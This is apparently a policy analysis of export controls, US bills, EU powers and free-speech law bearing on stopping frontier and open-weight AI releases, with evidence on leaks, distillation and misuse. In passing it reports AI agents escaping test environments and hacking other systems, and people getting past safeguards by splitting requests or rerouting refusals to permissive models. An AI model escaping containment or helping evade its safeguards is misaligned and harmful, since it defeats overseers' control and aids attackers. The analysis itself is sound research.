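On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies that draw a similar line. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers a simplified licence for open-source exports. The simplified licence implies that a new open-source release might need some kind of licence. If so, China would have more legal control over a future release like DeepSeek's than the United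 States has over an American equivalent.

### Bills before Congress

Several bills would give the federal government an explicit power over releases. None had become law by early December 2026.

The oldest proposal is the U.S. Congress's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that no developer could deploy a covered model without complying, and that the penalty would be at least $1 million a day. This goes well beyond a filing duty, but as the article describes it, developers would only have to take part in the tests, not pass them.

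In July 2026, two members of the House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to take emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

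The FRONTIER Act was introduced the same week. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. It grew out of a 269-page discussion draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Its sponsors revised it in November, so some details of the July text described below may have changed.

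On 19 November three other House members published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. They promised civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", but were still taking advice on the wording of the bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Senate Majority Leader John Thune has been negotiating an AI bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that their plan would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary could also ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

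| Proposal | What it covers | Power over a release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Models above 10^26 FLOP | No release unless the developer complies with federal testing | Publishing them counts as deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act (July 2026) | The most advanced systems | Emergency orders from Homeland Security | Hard to reconcile with a duty to keep a shutdown ability |
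| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Models above 10^26 FLOP | Temporary orders from the commerce secretary | Publishing them counts as deployment |
| SAFE AI Act (November 2026 outline) | Frontier models | Emergency orders in cases of serious and immediate danger | Depends on the bill text |
| Senate talks (September 2026) | Models with the most advanced abilities | Blocking of releases judged unsafe | Depends on the bill text |

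The Kill Switch Act would in effect ban open-weight releases of the most advanced systems if its shutdown duty extends to copies on other people's computers, because a developer cannot shut those down. If the duty covers only the copies a developer controls, the bill would hardly affect open-weight releases. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 limited its own shutdown rule in this way.

#### How a FRONTIER order would work

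The FRONTIER Act contains both a register of developers and a power to stop a model, but it keeps them separate. Large developers would register with a new under secretary of commerce, who would publish the list. Under section 8, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

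The registration requirement and the emergency power do not cover the same companies. A developer must register only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years. An emergency order could apply to any developer that has started training a model above 10^26 FLOP. A well-funded laboratory that trains such a model but has nothing on sale would therefore not be on the register, though it could still receive an order. Officials would have to find out about it some other way.

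Suppose Larkfield's tests in August 2027 show that Heron-2 can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, and the company still intends to publish the weights. The process would run roughly like this:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding and warns Larkfield, which gets a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent to wait.
2. A provisional order takes effect on 1 November. It states its basis and what Larkfield must do to have it lifted, and it expires after 45 days.
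3. By 16 December the secretary must make a full written finding to replace it with a final order, which lasts another 90 days, until 15 March 2028.
4. Larkfield can demand a fast hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington.
5. To keep the weights private after March, the secretary needs a fresh finding.

If Larkfield published anyway, it could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. These penalties are a serious deterrent, unlike New York's $1,000 a day.

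The time limits suit a hosted model, because the developer can repair its safeguards in a few weeks and resume sales, but they suit open weights less well. Heron-2 would be about as dangerous to publish in March as it was in November, so officials would have to justify the same order about four times a year until the world had better defences or the model had become obsolete. Some will consider this necessary to keep an emergency power from becoming permanent. A longer limit for weights would still make sense, because officials can lift a mistaken delay at any time but can't recall weights once they are published.

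Much would depend on the meaning of "imminent". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Read literally, this definition covers a risk that is present now even if the catastrophe is years away. A company would argue that this makes "imminent" meaningless and that the secretary must show that disaster is close. Under the company's reading, officials could rarely stop a model's publication, because the harm would come only after someone had downloaded the model and used it for months.

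For weapons, the bill also requires that the model's help be "not publicly available". Larkfield could argue that a downloadable Chinese model already gives the same help. The bill partly addresses this argument, because its exception for public information covers only information from a source "other than a foundation model". But it is unclear how the two provisions fit together, and a court would have to decide whether help from a rival's open-weight model counts as publicly available.

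Officials could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the power would never cover a small, efficient model with the same dangerous ability as a large one. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would presumably rule out another letter like the one to Anthropic, unless the department gave a different reason.

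For open weights, the July text improves on New York's law in one respect, by listing the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification". Larkfield would therefore probably have to publish a new report when Heron-2 went from hosted access to open download. But the report would be due "before or when" that happened, so Larkfield could publish it at the same time as the weights.

The rules on safety frameworks would take effect a year after the bill became law. The sponsors' summary mentions no separate delay for emergency orders, so those would presumably be available as soon as the bill became law. The July bill would also override state laws on the same subjects, and it names New York's as one of them. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act instead want their bill to set minimum requirements that states can exceed.

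### The European power to withdraw a model

The European Commission already has the power these bills would create. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a "request", but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that refuses.

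The Commission would normally take other steps before restricting a model. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, test the model or appoint experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a dangerous model. The Commission can then open a dialogue with the company and make any promises the company offers legally binding. The company can challenge a decision in the EU's courts. Unlike an order under the FRONTIER Act, a European restriction would not expire on a fixed date.

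A company puts a model on the market when it supplies the model in the course of business, even for free, so a firm that posts weights for Europeans to download is covered. A hobbyist or a university with no commercial purpose may not be covered.

The Commission's power to stop a model is least certain before release. The Act mostly doesn't apply to research and development until a model reaches the market. The duty to notify could therefore let the Commission know about a run for months while it still had no clear right to forbid the launch. It could warn the company that it would order a withdrawal on the first day. That works almost as well as a ban for a hosted model, but it may be too late for open weights, because people could already have downloaded copies.

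No order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is publicly known. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month, after their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Those investigations would be about how the companies contain their models during testing, so they may not show how the Commission would treat a dangerous release.

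### Whether publishing weights is free speech

An American developer could challenge a stop order under the First Amendment, which protects speech, especially against bans imposed before it happens (prior restraint). No appeals court is known to have ruled on whether model weights are speech. The nearest precedents concern encryption and guns.

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon under its export rules. When Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code (the human-readable text) of an encryption program he had written, officials said he needed a licence. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rules gave officials unlimited discretion,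 set no firm deadline and allowed no effective check by a court. The ruling has little formal force, because the full court agreed to rehear the case and the government changed its rules before the rehearing took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won a similar but narrower decision from another appeals court in 2000. The court held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that code also does things, and that courts should consider this when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

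The gun case is less encouraging for developers. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its files for printing a plastic pistol. The group sued, and in 2016 an appeals court declined to suspend the ban while the case continued. The majority thought the risk to national security outweighed a temporary loss of speech, partly because nobody can undo a publication. It left the constitutional question open. The federal government settled in 2018, but several states sued to block the settlement, and the courts never gave a clear answer.

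These rulings apply only partly to weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but nobody writes weights, and nobody can learn what a developer meant by reading hundreds of billions of numbers. The Bernstein panel did not extend its ruling on source code to object code, the machine-readable version of a program, which weights resemble more closely. Developers can reply that researchers exchange ideas by sharing weights, because they study how models work and build on each other's results. That is true of some downloads, but most people download a model to run it.

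The government's best argument is that, although publishing weights involves some speech, the order targets what the file does. Courts allow a rule of that kind if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. In 2001 another appeals court used this reasoning to uphold an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but found that the order targeted the program's ability to unlock the discs.

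This argument is stronger when the harm comes from what the software does, such as breaking into a power company's network on its own, than when it comes from information that a person reads and acts on. If the danger is that a model explains how to make a pathogen, a court might see the order as a restriction on content and demand a much better justification. The government did persuade a judge in 1979 to block a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case six months later, after others had published similar material.

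Courts may decide more of these cases on procedure than on the nature of model weights. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, allow prompt court review and carry the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come fairly close to this standard. The White House's unpublished framework has most of the defects that the Bernstein panel objected to, and so does an export letter that a company can hardly challenge. A temporary order against one model, backed by test results, therefore has a reasonable chance of surviving in court, much better than that of a rule that no one may publish a large model without permission.

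### The encryption rule: notice without a power to stop

In January 2000, after the encryption cases, the Commerce Department stopped requiring a licence to publish encryption source code. Foreign companies were already selling strong encryption, American firms were losing business, and the courts were becoming sceptical. Under the new rule, programmers could post code for anyone in the world to download, provided they emailed the government the web address or a copy of the code by the time it went online.

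The duty was very light. The programmer did not have to get approval or wait for a reply. The programmer had to send another email if the code moved to a new address but not if the code itself changed, so officials knew where a program was but not necessarily how it had changed. In 2021 Commerce dropped the email requirement for published encryption code unless the code used non-standard methods.

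So for two decades the United States effectively kept a list of published encryption programs while letting anyone distribute them without restriction. The list may have helped the intelligence agencies keep up with the field, but it did not let them hold back any program and was not designed to.

A similar rule for model weights would cost little and would probably survive a free-speech challenge, since publishers would only have to identify what they were publishing. But an email on the day of release would do little against misuse, because people would already be downloading the model, so Congress would have to require notice some weeks before release. Even a short compulsory wait is a mild prior restraint, so the law would have to let publication go ahead automatically when the wait ended, unless officials had used a separate power to stop that particular model.

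## Can a government keep a model's weights from spreading?

A government can keep a model's weights from spreading while only the developer and its cloud company hold them. After publication, an order can make copies harder to find but cannot recall them. Even an order that everyone obeys covers only one model, and most of its benefit ends when a developer abroad publishes a comparable one. In late 2026, a comparable model would probably take three to seven months to appear for a frontier model, and no time for one already weaker than the best Chinese release.

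### Why weights are harder to contain than a pathogen

Model weights are easier to copy and move than pathogens, even though pathogens multiply. Growing anthrax takes a laboratory and some skill, and each vial that changes hands has to travel as a parcel, which in the US needs the government's approval. Anyone with a computer can make an exact copy of a file of weights and send it over the ordinary internet, without an approved carrier. The original stays where it was, so its owner may not notice.

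The size of the file is not much of an obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026, comes from the Chinese company Moonshot and has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. If a compressed copy uses half a byte for each:

file size = (3 × 10^12) × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 terabytes

That fits on a 2-terabyte drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

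Running the model is harder. Just holding the weights in memory would take 19 H100 chips, which in practice means renting three eight-chip servers. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $48 an hour. A criminal group could afford this, but a teenager might struggle to. This barrier doesn't last long either. An August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

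### What an order achieves at four moments

Suppose the government has clear legal power to stop a release and uses it against Larkfield, the invented company that plans to publish Heron-2's weights in November 2027.

Before training ends, the weights exist only as checkpoints, the copies a developer saves in case hardware fails. Forty named employees have access. Officials have the most control at this point but the least evidence, because nobody can test the finished model yet. They would do better to order stronger protection against theft than to decide whether to allow the model's release.

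The best time for a stop order is before release, when officials have test results and a company that obeys the law will keep its copies private. The remaining dangers are that someone steals the weights, a customer with early access leaks them, or a rival uses hosted access to imitate the model.

**Just after release**, a delay of even a few hours can let many more copies spread. Suppose the order arrives after two days and Larkfield deletes its files at once. If each person with a copy sent it to one other person every 3 hours and 20 minutes, the number of copies would have doubled 14 times by then, from one to about 16,000. Real downloads would be less regular, but officials still could not hope to find every copy.

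Months after a model's weights become public, users have compressed the model, retrained it and posted the results under other names. Universities and businesses would probably comply with an order to delete their copies, but people planning a crime would not. The order could still stop companies from offering the model as a service.

### Leaks and takedowns since 2023

In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models only to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent. People who download a torrent also send pieces of the file to others, so there is no central copy to delete.

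Meta sent takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, but the torrent kept working. Within days a programmer had the smallest model running on a laptop. In July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Copyright was a doubtful basis for the takedowns, since US law protects human authorship and a computer calculates the weights. A stop order would have had a firmer legal basis, but it could not have shut down the torrent either.

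In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked one of the French company's models. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak and said the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark for tracing its source. A watermark may help a company find out who leaked a model, but it does not get the model back.

In the most recent known case, Hugging Face took down a model marketed for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported in November that many similar models remained. In July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Many of these are probably too weak to help an attacker much. But if the largest hosting site struggles to enforce its own policy on openly labeled models, it will find disguised copies of a banned model much harder to catch.

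### Which intermediaries a government can still reach

**Model-hosting sites** are the easiest for a government to reach. Hugging Face has a great deal to lose by defying an American order, particularly since Nvidia bought it. Removing a model there would keep many casual users from getting it. But an American order does not bind ModelScope, a similar site run by the Chinese company Alibaba, and it would not stop people from sharing the model by torrent.

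Cloud companies could stop offering the model as a ready-made service, which would hinder the many people who cannot afford the chips to run it. They would find it harder to stop a customer who rents 24 chips and loads a private copy, because they don't normally inspect customers' files, and customer checks designed to find frontier training runs would not detect an order that small.

**Payment services** can put pressure on sites that sell access or depend on subscriptions. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, lost its card processor in a dispute over explicit content. That same month, it banned models made to imitate real people. The news site 404 Media reported that by July users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. Payment companies also can't put pressure on people who share files for free.

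### Routes around a national order

#### Foreign models

The simplest and most important route is downloading a model from another country. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in August 2026, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). A US register would record how those models were trained only if their developers chose to file, and the US could not enforce a stop order against a company with no American business.

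US trade sanctions have not kept Chinese models from spreading. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by October the US had not put any Chinese developer on its Entity List over claims that they copied American models. The list restricts what American firms may sell to a company, but it does not stop Americans from downloading the company's models. The US had already listed Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025, and the company later published GLM-5.3, one of the most capable hacking models available for download.

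Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoint is the supply of advanced chips, because a developer with fewer chips takes longer to catch up. Chip controls may therefore do more than an order against a single American model.

Some Chinese developers have started to delay releases themselves. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given that reason, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the effects of that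 training are stored in the weights, so a private copy would run without Z.ai's screening and monitoring.

Z.ai had released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 by late September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

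#### Theft

Someone can steal a model's weights even if the developer hasn't released them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws.

The large size of the file helps defenders somewhat. If a data centre limits unexplained outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, a thief needs about 17 days to send out 1.5 terabytes, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic introduced similar limits in 2025. These limits do not stop an employee from carrying out a drive. A foreign government that stole a model would also have good reason to keep the theft secret.

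#### Distillation

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, doesn't require access to the original weights. An early example is Alpaca, which Stanford researchers made in March 2023. They collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, for a total of less than $600. Alpaca was far weaker than the best models, but it showed that a developer could cheaply copy some of their behaviour.

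The practice has since grown much larger. In September 2026 three US agencies, including the FBI, accused six Chinese firms of extracting abilities on a large scale from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Anthropic responded with technical defences. One stops users from editing the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, Zhou reports.

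It is unclear how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. According to a Chinese commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), Moonshot says Kimi K3's progress came from its own changes to the design. The commentary argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on copying, since it improved after American companies had strengthened their defences. This is some evidence against total dependence, but weak evidence about partial dependence, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of a model from July and Moonshot could have collected outputs before the defences were in place.

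So a stop order that only keeps the weights private does not stop the model's capabilities from spreading. If Larkfield is still allowed to sell hosted access to anyone, rivals can learn from Heron-2 throughout the delay. Limiting access to vetted customers would slow rivals, but it would also take the model away from most honest users.

### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on a general index to the day the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. Kimi was still the best open model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. On Epoch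 AI's index, the lag averaged four months in the first part of 2026.

Open models are further behind at hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a slightly wider range in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, found that the gap had broadly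 held. Mythos 5 came out in June, and Kimi's weights were released about five months later, in November.

Scores on public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are a better guide to how a model handles something new. On the other hand, AISI did not tune the open models for its tasks, as a serious attacker might. Three to seven months is a reasonable range for planning, but it could be wrong for any particular ability.

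### How much time an order buys

Suppose the US blocks an open-weight release for twelve months, and a foreign developer publishes a comparable model after four. During the first four months, the public cannot download anything as capable. During the other eight, the order holds back the American model, but anyone who wants the same abilities can get them elsewhere. So:

time gained = the shorter of the order's length and the wait for a comparable model = 4 months

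This calculation assumes that the blocked model would have been the most capable one available for download, which is often not the case. Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026. Ergo scored 323 on the index Raschka chose, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, had already been available for 27 days. Blocking Ergo would not have delayed public access to that level of general ability, though it might have helped if Ergo had some dangerous skill that Kimi lacked.

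Officials will not know in advance when a foreign model will appear. A simple way to allow for this is to assume that it is equally likely to arrive at any moment, with an average wait of L months. If the order lasts T months, then:

expected time gained = L × (1 − e^(−T/L))

| Average wait for a comparable model | 3-month order | 6-month order | 12-month order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 months | 2.6 months | 2.9 months |
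| 4 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 months | 3.8 months |
| 6.5 months | 2.4 months | 3.9 months | 5.5 months |
| 24 months | 2.8 months | 5.3 months | 9.4 months |

With an average wait of four months for someone to publish a comparable model, extending an order from six months to twelve gains only about three more weeks of delay on average, but restricts the developer and its users for another six months. An order should therefore lapse, or at least come up for review, when a comparable model is published. The FRONTIER Act's July text allows 135 days before officials need a fresh finding, which would cover much of the likely wait.

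#### What defenders could do with the time

The best example of a useful delay is one that a company chose. Fasano and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, an open model with similar skills, arrived about five months later. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had already closed the gap. Uren was right that open models were catching up but too dismissive of the delay, since defenders used those months to find flaws before attackers had a comparable open model.

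Once a flaw is found, software makers have to write a fix and get it to users, and attackers can study a published fix to learn what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, from fixes that had been published but not yet shipped. Defenders should therefore use a delay in the spread of weights to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, as well as to look for more flaws.

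A few months would help less against biological threats. Companies that make DNA to order could check their customers more carefully, and hospitals could review their plans, but developing and producing a new vaccine would normally take longer.

#### When the gain would be larger

An order gains more time when the model is well ahead of anything available for download, especially in an area such as hacking where open models lag further, and when few foreign developers are close behind. Cooperation with other countries would help most, above all with China, because its developers are the most likely to publish the next comparable model. If the average wait for that publication rose from four months to 24, a one-year order would gain more than nine months instead of fewer than four. The delay to GLM-5.3 and China's draft export controls suggest that some cooperation is possible, but neither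 amounts to an agreement to hold back dangerous weights.

### The case for publishing weights

An order also has drawbacks, because open models do a lot of good. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. Outside researchers can examine an open model's internals, change it and repeat other people's experiments. With a closed model, the developer may alter or withdraw it halfway through a study.

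Open models also make the market more competitive. A long test run in AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model was also weaker. Once the weights are public, any company with enough chips can sell access. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve those customers.

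Open weights can also help defenders. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the company defended itself with the open-weights model GLM-5.2 because a commercial model had refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Defenders often need to do things that look like an attack, such as examining malicious code, and a closed model's safeguards may block this work. Better access for verified defenders would solve part of this problem, but a company may not have time to apply during an emergency.

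Open weights also make users independent of a few firms and the governments that can give them orders. When the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in June, the public lost access to them. People who had downloaded an open model would have kept it. This makes open weights hard to control, but it is also a good reason for a foreign hospital or a small software company to prefer them. If the US blocks its own open models, many of these users will choose Chinese ones.

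American policy has mostly favoured open-weight models. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, recommended monitoring these models instead of restricting them, because it did not think there was enough evidence at the time to justify limits. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with set warning signs and be ready to act. It also recommended judging open models by the risk they add beyond closed models and other existing technology. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models.

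The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing new models reportedly exempts open-weight models made by US companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). China's state news agency adds in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (新华网, 2026) that such models might still face review later if their abilities improved sharply. A review at that point may come too late to keep the weights from spreading.

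The 2024 advice still seems mostly right for models no more dangerous than those already available for download, since blocking them gains little or no time. The case for an exemption is much weaker when an American developer is about to publish a model well ahead of every other open model. Officials need to test that model before its weights are released.

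## Would a register reduce misuse?

A register of training runs would probably prevent only a small share of misuse, mostly through the conditions a government attached to it. Registers list the companies that make models, so they don't include the people who misuse them. Those people mostly reach well-known models through ordinary accounts, stolen credentials or resellers, or they download a copy.

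### Where misuse happens

Developers publish the best evidence on misuse, but they cannot see how people use downloaded copies of their models. Their threat reports therefore cover misuse through hosted access in detail and misuse of open weights hardly at all. Readers cannot use these reports to judge which is more common.

#### Hosted models

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

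Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individual cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist used only stolen API keys for a month. These are the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so the activist's traffic blended in with the key owners' traffic.

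A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the group hid the purpose of the work and split it across many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why.

The biology cases are harder to judge, because the people involved were working scientists and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. In May 2026 the company found a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Its filters blocked this subject on the stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones and got mostly clerical help.

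The same month, the filters blocked a grant application about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the application to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and later routed refused requests to more permissive models.

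Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so we can't use them to estimate how common each kind of misuse is. But they show that people can do serious work toward a weapon or a large data theft with well-known models. Only one of the cases, which involved distillation, involved the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

#### Open-weight models

In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used an open-weight model from Alibaba to write commands for searching infected computers. The team linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The model has 32 billion parameters and took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, so neither the EU nor the American threshold would have covered it.

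Image models have probably done more harm. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated images of child sexual abuse on one dark web forum. Offenders can make such images at home with open models that need far less compute than any of these thresholds.

The evidence on fraud is more reassuring. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested 14 text models and found that they offered little practical help, although "uncensored" open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with guardrails.

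Many open models will answer dangerous questions even before anyone removes their safeguards. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American company Reflection AI published with its first open-weight model, compares 13 open models on 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should refuse. Beam refused 65% of them, but ten of the others refused at most 36%.

#### Small specialised tools

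In 2022 researchers showed that a drug-discovery model, when set to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, could propose 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. They made none of the molecules. Epoch AI has catalogued 1,196 AI models for biology, but no known attack has depended on one.

These tools may matter more when combined with a general model. In May 2026, Anthropic banned an account whose owner had used Claude to build a program for designing venom-like molecules. The stated aim was to find new painkillers, but the program could also have designed paralysing agents. A register might list the large model used to write such a program, but it would almost certainly not list the program itself.

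OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers may also use different models at different stages of an operation, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts. The 2025 report of the same name describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Better safeguards on one product may therefore move part of the work to other products rather than stop it.

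### How much models help

The harm a register could prevent also depends on how much models add to people's ability to cause harm. The best evidence comes from trials that compare people who use AI with people who do not.

#### Biology in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn the main steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 with safety filters off.

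Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core steps, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models of that age are therefore likely to give a modest benefit but unlikely to give a large one. A pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had only ten participants, too few to settle the question.

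One explanation is that text cannot teach manual skill. Another is that the AI gave bad advice, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found by reading the participants' chats and notebooks for *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, the AI users had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right pieces, but only 29 went on to use pieces and a method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 21% of the 56 but 41% of the 29. The 29 may have been more able, so better advice would not necessarily have raised the whole group's success rate to 41%. But bad advice clearly held some people back, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

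*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience was never much protection, because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since five novices completed the core steps in eight weeks without any AI. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

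#### Biology on a computer or on paper

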